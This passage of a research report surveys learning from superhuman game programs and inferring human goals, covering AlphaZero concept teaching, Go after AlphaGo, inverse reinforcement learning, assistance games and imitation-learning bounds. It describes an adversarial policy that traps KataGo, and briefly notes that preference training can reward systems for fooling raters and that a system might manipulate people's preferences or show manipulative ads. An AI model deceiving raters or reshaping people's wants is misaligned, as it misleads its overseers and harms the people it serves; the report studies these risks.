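Here z⁺(t) is the list of numbers in one layer of the network at step t of the preferred line, z⁻(t) is the same for a rejected line, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the plan is to make the pieces more active, for instance, v should pick out whatever the network uses to represent activity. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality reverses.

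This procedure produces many candidate concepts, some well known to players and others relevant to only one position. Schut and colleagues first tested whether they could teach each concept to another program. For the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. Students improved much more with these examples than with random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

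A second filter compared AlphaZero's games with those of human grandmasters. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept from the network's internal patterns for each set of games, and kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better fit. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original ones. Passing the test means that human games, as AlphaZero's network represents them, express the concept less well than its own games do, but it doesn't prove that no person has ever had the idea.

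Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for them, and went on to new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
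| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. (The paper gives the fourth grandmaster's gain as 6 percentage points, but the scores imply 9.) Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because if each concept counts as one observation, eight gains, three ties and two losses that add up to 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.32. At that minimum, the average gain would still be more than two standard errors from zero, compared with about seven using the reported error.

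So the improvement is probably real, but its cause is uncertain. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may just have primed the players to look for complex, counterintuitive moves, though they think players of this level are less susceptible to that. A grandmaster who had learned only that the natural move is usually wrong in these puzzles might also score better. A control group could settle the question by studying AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before taking the same final test. Schut and colleagues ran that comparison with their student networks but not with people. They also didn't test whether anyone played better chess afterwards or still remembered the ideas months later.

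One of the puzzles shows the difficulty the players faced. The grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, where a black pawn can drive it back, and then retreats it to e3. The detour lures Black's pawn to h6 and weakens the king, though it looks like a waste of time. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better, but the same sacrifice would lose without the pawn on h6.

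The researchers describe this concept vaguely, as something like using tactical threats to improve one's pieces, and they admit that their description may miss part of the idea. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards, so he learned to find some of the moves although nobody could say exactly what he had learned. This result is closer to skill-compatibility than to explanation, except that the partner's skill changed instead of the system's moves.

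Language models might be able to teach in words. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that a system discuss a concept with a person, offer examples and set quizzes to find gaps in understanding. The person is then tested on whether they can predict if the system would say the concept applies to new positions. Unlike the grandmaster study, this would test the concept itself and not only the choice of move, but it is still a proposal. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that models can now explain their moves in English and suggests that this could speed up learning. However, a fluent explanation may not give the real reason for a move, just as the translator's argument could differ from the solver's reasoning.

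### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Go offers evidence from far more people, because professionals have had superhuman programs to study for years. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) examined more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. It measured the quality of each decision by using a superhuman program to estimate how far the player's chance of winning fell short of what it would have been with the program's own choice of move. Decisions became significantly better after superhuman AI appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation, and these moves became more closely associated with good decisions.

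Those results fit the idea that AI freed players from tradition, but they also fit copying. A move that a professional has memorised from a program counts as new the first time it appears in a human game. The measure of quality also rewards agreement with a program, so it can't distinguish understanding from memory. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often people choose the same moves as such programs, and suggests that people are copying the programs. A copied move that wins is still useful to a professional, but it is weaker evidence that people can follow the program's play in positions they haven't studied.

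Comparing play before and after 2016 also can't rule out other causes, and Shin and colleagues say only that AI "may have" prompted the change. The best causal evidence comes from a natural experiment described in *Computers and chess masters*. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while peers who had access did. Military service could have held those players back in other ways, but the timing also suggests that AI was the cause. The quality of play hardly changed until a free version of such a program came out in early 2017, then rose by about two percentage points in under two years. Younger players gained much more than older ones.

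The public could replay AlphaGo's games against Lee from March 2016, so the delay suggests that watching a superhuman program's moves isn't enough. Players gained when they could enter their own positions into a program and examine the continuations it analysed. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) likewise found that seeing an AI's reasoning process seems to improve people's decisions.

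In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) traced a different quality, which they call tension, from 1980 to 2026. Tension is high when many parts of the board depend on one another, so that a single move can affect several groups of stones. They measure it by adding a stone at random, repeating this many times, and using the Go program KataGo to find the groups and disputed areas whose prospects change together. Tension in professional games was fairly stable until 2007, rose from 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019 and has stayed high.

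The rise in tension therefore began eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee. Cerioli and colleagues connect its start to early programs that used Monte Carlo tree search, such as Crazy Stone, but the only evidence is that the dates coincide. Random play produces more tension than professional play, and tension falls as amateurs get stronger, so high tension is not in itself a sign of skill. The paper's analysis of errors also supports less than its title suggests. Professionals now enter more complicated positions, but in close games their error rate still climbs as the fights accumulate, while the programs in the comparison seem to keep theirs low throughout.

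### A flaw that no competent player would have

People who learn from a superhuman program in this way assume that its play is sound. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) gave reason to doubt this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it began to win. It learned only from its own moves, and when it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies.

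The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule and trained a new adversary, using about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

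| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 simulations | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million simulations | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million simulations | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. The adversary still won most games when KataGo ran ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on good home equipment. Yet the adversary is bad at Go and loses to human amateurs. An average measure of strength such as an Elo rating can't reveal a weakness like this, because ordinary opponents hardly ever expose it.

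KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions where the trap was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version that used only 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games at 4,096 simulations and 17.5 per cent of 40 games at 100,000. It still relied on capturing a ring, in a slightly different way. The defence had made the attack harder without removing the fault. The researchers thought that much more training of this kind might make KataGo too hard to exploit in practice.

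The type of mistake is as worrying for a human supervisor as the number of mistakes. KataGo had been public since 2019, and professionals used it to analyse their games, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited this fault before. The program's own estimate did not show the problem either. People who treat its evaluations as correct can repeat its mistakes. Studies that use such a program to judge human moves can too, although these rings are probably too rare to affect averages over millions of moves.

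Human-like programs have exploitable faults too. A Maia model that always plays its top choice falls into the same trap every time, and BRBot learned to exploit the blunders of a network that imitated Diplomacy players. Such faults are easier to anticipate when they resemble mistakes that people make. These experiments don't show which kind of program is harder to exploit, because Wang and colleagues trained their adversaries only against KataGo. Human-like programs are also much weaker, so an opponent may be able to beat one without exploiting a particular fault.

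The attack is a good example of people learning from a machine. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the authors, worked out the method from the adversary's game records and then used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, which is normally a hopeless handicap. Pelrine's success was measured by whether he won, whereas the grandmasters' was measured by whether they agreed with AlphaZero. Other players have since used the same idea to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai.

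## Learn what people want instead of what they do

Pelrine and the grandmasters both studied programs that play to win, and the rules of a game define winning. Outside games, somebody has to write the reward function. Training a program to copy people avoids this, but people make mistakes in pursuing their aims, and the program copies those too. To do better than people at what they are trying to do, a program must infer their aims from their behaviour without copying the mistakes.

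An aim also carries over to new situations better than a habit does. A chess player's usual opening moves help little in Chess960, where the pieces start in a different order, but the player still wants to checkmate the opponent. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give similar reasons for preferring a reward function to a copied policy: the system may have to outperform people, work in new environments or be interpretable.

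### Inferring a goal from actions

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with a policy, or a record of someone's actions, and looks for a reward function that would make those actions optimal. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, from a reward function to a policy that earns as much reward as possible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the inverse task in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

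Usually, many reward functions would make the observed behaviour optimal. If every outcome is worth zero, for example, any behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and dealt with it using a rule of thumb, choosing the reward function that best separates the observed behaviour from worse alternatives.

The ambiguity does little harm if the goal is only to match an expert. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) presents an algorithm that performs almost as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own reward function, even though it may never recover that function. Surpassing the expert is harder, because a system that optimises the wrong reward function can depart from both the expert's behaviour and the expert's aim.

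People also make mistakes, so an observer who assumes that every action is optimal will misread them. The usual remedy is the *noisily rational* model, in which the probability of an action a rises exponentially with its value Q(a):

P(a) ∝ exp(β · Q(a)).

β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks good actions. At β = 0 the person acts at random, and when β is large they almost always take the best action. This is the anchored policy from earlier in the report, with β = 1/λ and an anchor that gives every action the same probability. There a system used the formula to choose its actions, but here an observer uses it in reverse, as the robot hand's observer did, to infer the person's values from their action.

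### A lost queen

Suppose a chess player chooses among four moves. Three keep the game level, with an expected score of 0.5. The fourth loses the queen to a bishop on the far side of the board, which lowers the expected score to 0.05. The player overlooks the bishop and makes the fourth move.

The observer considers two possible aims, winning and losing. For a player who wants to lose, the value of a move is one minus the expected score. Before the move, the observer thinks one player in 1,000 wants to lose. A player who wants to win makes the queen-losing move with probability 1/(1 + 3e^(0.45β)), and one who wants to lose makes it with probability 1/(1 + 3e^(−0.45β)).

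| β | Chance of the move if the player wants to win | Chance if the player wants to lose | Probability, after the move, that the player wanted to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4% | 76% | 2.2% |
| 10 | 0.37% | 97% | 21% |
| 20 | 0.004% | over 99.9% | 96% |

An observer who assumes near-perfect rationality, with β = 20, concludes that the player almost certainly gave the queen away on purpose. Lowering β to 5 avoids this conclusion, but the observer then expects careless play even in positions where people rarely make mistakes, and learns less from each good move.

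The model's underlying fault is that it makes the chance of a mistake depend only on how bad the mistake is. People overlook a distant bishop much more often than a pawn on the next square, even if either could capture the queen. Suppose the observer keeps β at 20 but also assumes that players fail to notice this bishop 10 per cent of the time, and that all four moves then look equally good to them. A player who wants to win will then make the losing move about 2.5 per cent of the time, and one who wants to lose will make it about 92 per cent of the time. With this change, the probability that the player wanted to lose falls from 96 to 3.6 per cent. Networks that predict blunders could estimate how often people make such oversights.

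In this example, a few more moves would also correct the observer, because a player who wanted to lose would not keep passing up other chances to lose. The observer is harder to correct when the player's mistakes are systematic. If the player overlooks distant bishops in every game, more games only make it seem more likely that the player wants to win but likes losing queens to distant bishops. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that repeated mistakes mislead any observer who assumes noisy rationality.

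The improved model of error depends on knowing what people want. Researchers can count blunders in chess because they already know that the players want to win. In most of life the aim isn't known in advance, so an observer must learn both the aim and the pattern of mistakes from the same behaviour.

### Why simplicity does not pick the right aim

Armstrong and Mindermann examined this harder problem. They describe a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which is whatever procedure turns R into behaviour, biases included. Applying p to R gives the person's policy π, so p(R) = π. They generously assume that the observer knows π exactly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, and ask whether the observer can then work out p and R.

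For the player who lost the queen, at least four kinds of explanation fit everything the player ever does.

| What the player wants | How the player chooses moves |
|---|---|
| To win | Sensibly, with occasional oversights |
| To make exactly the moves the player makes | Perfectly |
| Nothing | By a fixed habit that ignores all aims |
| To lose | By systematically working against that aim, with occasional oversights |

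Every reward function fits the observed behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour. Watching the person in more environments can remove much of the degeneracy that Ng and Russell described, provided the person acts optimally, but it won't necessarily remove this ambiguity. The possible harm is also large, because whatever policy a system adopts without knowing which reward function is right, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

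When several explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any program that produces a planner and a reward function can be turned into a program for the person's behaviour by adding one instruction, which applies the planner to the reward function. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour. The pairs in the table's two middle rows come close to that minimum, because each adds only a line or two to the program for the behaviour.

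The sensible explanation of a person's behaviour probably needs more information than the wrong ones. It has to specify how far each action fell short of what the person wanted, and the behaviour alone doesn't settle that. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine, so a sensible explanation would have to include how much of each price was due to bias. If that takes extra information, a preference for simplicity favours the wrong explanations.

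The explanation in which the player wants to lose raises a different problem, because it is almost as simple as the sensible one. It reverses both the reward function and what the planner does with it. That adds only two minus signs to the program, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish an aim from its exact opposite.

The argument about opposites is a proof that holds for any reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is a single character, but they would need to know the sensible pair already. The claim that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones is a conjecture. Nobody can write down the sensible pair and measure its complexity, so the claim rests on examples of bias and on the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality.

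### What an observer has to assume

People judge each other's aims and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions they could not have learned from observation alone. The researchers call these *normative assumptions*, and hope that a few of them will be enough and that data can supply the rest. One is that chess players usually want to win. Another might be that a groan after a move is a sign that the move was a mistake. The groan is itself behaviour, so an observer can read it as regret only by already assuming that groans express regret.

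They also suggest looking at how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet with a strong hand. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. Her calculation is different in each case, so an observer who could inspect it could tell the two aims apart, as long as the observer knew what each step referred to. That would be hard to work out for a human brain.

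*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) gives some mathematical support for weak assumptions. It analyses how wrong an observer's model of behaviour can be before the inferred reward function misleads. An observer who assumes perfect rationality has no margin for error, but one who assumes noisy rationality can be wrong about a great deal and still infer a reward function that recommends the right actions, as long as the person takes every action with some probability and the best action most often. In chess, this means players may err in any pattern, provided that the most common move in each position is the best one. That assumption is weak, but it fails in the positions where help would be most valuable, such as a trap that 60 per cent of players fall into.

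The result also explains why β need not matter in the long run, although the conclusion about the lost queen depended on it. The result assumes an observer who has seen enough to know the whole policy, in which case a wrong β changes only the scale of the inferred rewards. If the observer has seen only a single move, a different β can lead to the opposite conclusion.

The inferred reward function is much more sensitive to errors in two other assumptions. One is the *discount factor* γ (gamma), by which a reward loses value with each step of delay, and the other is how the world responds to actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that however small the error in either, the inferred reward function may be almost unrelated to the true one. In their earlier paper, they had presumed that small errors in these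 assumptions would do only small harm.

The reason is that behaviour hides some rewards completely. Give each position s a bonus Φ(s), and let a step from s to s′ earn

γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole course of action these amounts cancel, apart from the bonus of the starting position, so they never affect what anyone does. But they cancel only if the observer assumes the right γ. If the observer assumes 0.99 and the true value is 0.98, each step leaves a remainder of 0.01 · Φ(s′). A bonus of 1,000 leaves 10, which outweighs a reward of 1 for winning the game. The remainder can be arbitrarily large, because behaviour puts no limit on the size of the bonuses.

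This is a worst-case result, and a learning program may never choose a reward function with enormous hidden bonuses. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting which reward functions the program considers could rule out such cases, provided the restriction doesn't exclude the true one. That restriction would be one more normative assumption. They still regard the results as a serious challenge to inferring preferences from behaviour, and anyone who claims that a particular method is safe from them now needs to show why.

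### Assistance games

*Assistance games* let the system learn what a person wants while it helps, instead of only watching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced them to correct two faults in watching people, inferring their reward function and then pursuing it. First, a robot that learns from someone's mornings that coffee is desirable might try to get coffee for itself, when it should bring that person coffee. Second, someone who makes coffee efficiently teaches the robot less than someone who slows down, shows it where the spare beans are and lets it ask about the buttons.

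An assistance game has two players, a human and a machine, who share one reward function:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ).

Here s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the two players' actions, and θ (theta) is everything about the human's goal that only the human knows. The machine starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the human act. Its score depends on θ, so it has a reason to learn more about θ, and the human has a reason to teach it.

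Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the game with paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Acting alone, the human would make two staples, worth 1.02 together. A robot that expects people to act this way learns only that θ is below 0.5. It uses the average of that range, 0.25, as its estimate and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9.

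If the human makes one of each instead, the human's own items are worth 1.00. But the robot concludes that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint strategy, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. The human is acting to make their goal legible to the robot, much as Dragan's robot hand exaggerated its path to make its goal legible to a person.

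The researchers tested the idea by having a simulated human steer a robot across a grid where some areas were worth more than others. With 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot estimated the reward function better from routes designed to teach than from routes that only collected reward. In one example, the reward-collecting route went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid, while the teaching route visited both good areas.

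The same simulation varied how rational the robot assumed the human to be, and an intermediate setting worked best. A robot that assumes the human acts randomly learns nothing from what the human does, while one that assumes the human acts perfectly cannot distinguish between the many reward functions that share the same best route.

Assistance games still have the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described. The machine needs a model of how θ leads to human actions, and if that model is wrong, the machine's conclusions about θ are wrong too. But the game lets the machine collect better evidence, from corrections and from people who are trying to make themselves understood.

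### A building assistant in Minecraft

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only when there were about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, an assistant helps a person build a house from blocks in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 cells. Only the person can see the blueprint. Each correct change to a block earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1 point, whoever makes it. The assistant trains on houses that people designed, so it can learn what houses tend to look like, and it is tested on houses that were not in its training.

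A standard reinforcement learning method barely helped. The assistant learned to place almost no blocks because most of those it placed early in training were wrong. AssistanceZero works better because it separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero with a network that also predicts which type of block belongs in each cell and what the person will do next. Monte Carlo tree search uses these predictions to look ahead without knowing the goal or the person's next action.

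Training takes far more games than people could play, so the assistant practises with a simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models. The table compares three of them with real people. The penalty is the same measure as in Maia's training, averaged over the actions of people building alone, and lower is better.

| Model of the person | Prediction penalty | Share of the house built alone in 10 minutes |
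|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, trained only for reward | 6.85 | 100% |
| Behavioural cloning | 1.89 | 41% |
| Cloning combined with search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The model trained only for reward builds much too efficiently and predicts people badly. Behavioural cloning predicts people best, but its small errors accumulate and it builds too slowly. The model in the third row uses the anchored search of Jacob and colleagues and comes close to people on both measures. Assistants that practised with it were the most helpful across the range of simulated partners, and those that practised with reward-only models were the least helpful. In this experiment, a system that infers what people want worked best when it also had a good imitation of what they do.

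The researchers compared the finished assistant, AssistanceZero, with two based on imitation. One had learned to predict a builder's next action without seeing the blueprint, and acted when it was confident. The other had additional training on recordings of an experienced player helping people. Over 1,000 simulated games, the imitators built 2.3 and 2.9 per cent of the house, while AssistanceZero built 26 per cent. AssistanceZero also reduced the simulated person's block actions from 245 to 179, while the imitators reduced them by only about five.

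The comparison is somewhat unfair to imitation. The recordings of the experienced helper came from just nine games, whereas AssistanceZero could practise at length and receive a score for every block. The researchers also did not test the full method that developers use for language models, which adds learning from human ratings, because they thought it hard to rate a single action such as a step to the left.

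Sixteen participants each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the second imitator, with AssistanceZero and with an experienced human helper. Without knowing which helper they had, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. When it had built something wrong and the participant broke one or two of the blocks, it removed the rest.

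These results are encouraging, but the study was small and the case was easy. The participants had an exact blueprint in front of them and little opportunity to change their minds, so the goal the assistant had to discover was already clear and complete.

### Learning from comparisons

People can often recognise a good result that they could not produce. Somebody who has never steered a racing boat can see that a boat going round in circles is not racing. Researchers can therefore ask people to compare results rather than demonstrate a task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, describes the procedure as a loop. The system acts, people watch pairs of short clips of its behaviour and say which clip they prefer, and a network learns a reward function from their answers. The system then trains on that reward function and produces new clips.

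To turn choices into numbers, the network usually relies on the *Bradley–Terry* model. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two results, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. If 75 per cent of people prefer A to B, A's reward is ln 3, or about 1.1, higher than B's. If 75 per cent also prefer B to C, the model predicts that 90 per cent will prefer A to C, even if nobody has compared them. Elo ratings use the same method to rate players from their wins and losses. A difference of 1 in reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

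The formula is also the noisily rational model with two options and β = 1, so it shares that model's weakness of treating mistakes as random slips that become rarer as the difference in value grows. If most judges overlook the distant bishop, they will prefer the move that loses the queen, and the network will learn to score that move highly. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that raters can give high marks to unhelpful actions that fool them, which rewards a system for deceiving people. Such errors matter more as a system optimises the learned reward more thoroughly.

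Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in assistance games instead. A coding assistant, for example, would earn its reward by passing tests that the simulated user can't see, so it would gain nothing by fooling the user. The proposal has no results so far, and it works only if somebody can write tests that capture what the user wants. Having to write such tests brings back the problem of specifying the reward function, at least during training.

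### Whether preferences are the right target

Disagreement between people causes a different problem. If 60 per cent of people prefer short answers and 40 per cent prefer long ones, the Bradley–Terry model gives short answers a score 0.41 higher. It would give the same result if everyone slightly preferred short answers but chose inconsistently. A system trained on these scores will write short answers for everybody, and collecting more data of the same kind will not reveal that two groups want different things.

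In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make the broader objection that preferences are the wrong target even for a system that could learn them perfectly. They propose that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people it affects should have a say in those standards.

For example, an assistant may correctly infer that a chess player in a rated online game wants to win, and supply an engine's moves. It has then helped the player cheat. A good coach who understood the player's wishes no better than the assistant would still refuse, because a coach's role doesn't include helping players cheat.

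A system can also change people's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then infers from their purchases that they like the products. They work through a case in which a system that is slightly uncertain about a person's reward function maximises its expected reward by turning the person into someone easier to satisfy.

A defender of preferences can reply that the mathematics covers more than these examples suggest. In an assistance game, θ can hold any information about the shared goal, including the rules of fair play, the opponent's interests and a person's wish not to be manipulated. And if people are to agree on the standards for a role, a system that follows those standards must still learn what people meant from what they say and do, with all the difficulties of inference described above.

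I find no gap in that reply as far as the formalism goes, but it moves the hard part elsewhere.

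## Whether copying behaviour also copies values

A system that infers people's goals needs assumptions about how those goals lead to actions, and wrong assumptions can give it the wrong goal. Supporters of imitation hope to skip this step. If a sensible person would act acceptably, a system that does what the person would do should act acceptably too, and nobody has to work out what the person values. The argument runs as follows:

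1. In the situations the system will face, the person would act acceptably.
2. In those situations, the system acts as the person would.
3. Therefore, the system acts acceptably.

If an AI system acted as a particular person would in every situation, its own aims would make no practical difference. But researchers can check the match only in situations they have recorded or tested. In any other situation, the system's actions depend on what it learned from the records of that person's behaviour. It might have learned the person's values, or it might have learned habits or something else that happened to produce the same actions.

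### Whether the person would act acceptably

People rarely cause disasters, and they avoid many dangerous actions they would never think to list. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) point out in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that if people never do something, there might be an arbitrarily good reason for that. An AI that copies people faithfully also avoids those actions, whereas a reward function protects only what its writers remembered to include. Quantilizers rely on the same idea.

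Whether copying behaviour also copies values depends largely on whose behaviour the system copies. Online chess records include games by players who secretly consulted engines, and text from the web includes the words of swindlers and fictional villains. A system that copies 99 honest advisers and one dishonest one will give dishonest advice about 1 per cent of the time, if it reproduces their proportions faithfully.

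A person with a one-in-a-million chance of making a disastrous choice in each important decision will probably never make one, but a perfect copy that takes a million such decisions a day will make one a day on average. The records also can't show how people would behave with powers that nobody has had, such as the ability to run thousands of copies of themselves. The premise is most plausible for a system that copies a carefully chosen person and does an ordinary job at an ordinary pace.

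### How small errors grow

A network that learns from a careful driver has few examples of driving at the edge of the road, because the driver rarely goes there. If the network steers slightly wrong, it ends up near the edge, where it is more likely to make another mistake. The Minecraft builder trained by behavioural cloning did far worse than real people for this reason.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let ε be the average chance that the copy's action differs from the person's, measured in the situations the person gets into. Let T be the number of steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost. Then

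J(copy) ≤ J(person) + T²ε.

In the worst case, all the errors come on the first step. An average error rate of ε over T steps allows an error rate of Tε on that step. If an error there ruins all T steps, the loss is T, so the expected loss is Tε · T. The table uses an error rate of 0.1 per cent.

| Steps | Expected loss if each error affects one step | Worst case | Worst case as a share of all steps |
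|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 10% |
| 200 | 0.2 | 40 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 100% |

Errors spread evenly over a sequence can also do great harm. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) cite a case in which a program predicts each item from the one before, so a mistake makes the following items wrong until another mistake cancels it. By the formula they give, an error rate of 0.1 per cent leads to about 4.7 wrong items in a sequence of 100, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not carry over.

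The loss is much smaller if a person could recover from the copy's mistakes. Suppose a single wrong action adds at most u to the total loss when the person takes over afterwards. Ross and colleagues show that the extra loss is then at most uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the copy itself gets into. A driver can correct a slight swerve within a few steps, so u is small, but losing the queen in chess leaves a player at a disadvantage for the rest of the game, so u is large.

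Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to lower the error rate in those situations. The copy acts, the person says what they would have done in each situation it reached, and these answers are added to the training data for the next round. The method outperformed earlier ones at steering a kart in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros., where the demonstrator was a planning program instead of a person. But the copy has to make its mistakes before anyone can correct them, which is unacceptable when it is driving a car in traffic.

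### When the growth stops

The bound takes the error rate per step as given. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) restates a more hopeful theorem that Foster and colleagues proved in 2024. The theorem applies to behavioural cloning with the logarithmic penalty that Maia uses. Summed over a recording, that penalty measures the probability the model assigns to the whole sequence of actions, so training fits whole sequences as well as single steps.

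Suppose that training chooses among N candidate policies using n recordings, and that one of the candidates is exactly the person's policy. With probability at least 1 − δ,

D² ≤ 2 · ln(N/δ) / n.

D is the *Hellinger distance*, another measure of how far two distributions differ. Here it compares the copy's sequences with the person's, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. If each complete sequence gets a quality score between 0 and 1, the copy's average score is at most D below the person's. With a million candidates, 100,000 recordings and δ = 0.01, D is about 0.019, so the copy's average is less than 0.02 below the person's. This limit is the same for sequences of ten steps and of 10,000. In effect, the error per step falls as the recordings get longer, which removes the growth shown in the last column of the table.

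The theorem holds only if the person's policy is among the candidates. A driver may react to a siren that the cameras don't record, and a chess player to a clock that the Maia models ignore. In such cases, the error can again grow with the number of steps. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that even if the best candidate's squared distance from the person is ε², training may choose one whose squared distance is on the order of ε² times the number of steps. Ignoring constants, if the best candidate's squared distance is 0.0001 and there are 1,000 steps, the chosen candidate's could be 0.1.

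They show that no method that adds up a separate penalty for each step, including methods like DAgger that keep consulting the demonstrator, can avoid this factor in the worst case. Other ways of choosing a policy could avoid it in principle. But even for a simple family of models, they prove under a standard assumption from cryptography that no efficient algorithm gets far below the limit in general. Since no program is an exact model of a person, I would treat the positive theorem as describing the best case.

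Both the bound and the theorem also assume that the copy starts in the same kinds of situations as the person. Neither guarantees anything about a job that has no recordings.

### A copy that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator for a world that never restarts, so it gets no practice runs and can't undo mistakes such as crashing a car. It keeps a list of possible models of the person, each with a probability that it updates whenever it sees the person act. At every step, it considers only the most probable models and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These lowest values usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person to choose.

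Suppose two models of a chess player remain plausible. One gives move A a probability of 60 per cent and move B 40 per cent, while the other gives them 75 and 25. The imitator plays A 60 per cent of the time and B 25 per cent, and asks the player the other 15 per cent of the time. If any plausible model gives an action zero probability, the imitator never takes it on its own.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the requests become rarer over time and that, with high probability, the imitator's own choices converge on the person's. Their main theorem shows that if an event would have been very unlikely with the person in charge, there is a limit on how likely it can be under the imitator. This holds for any event, so nobody has to define in advance which ones are dangerous.

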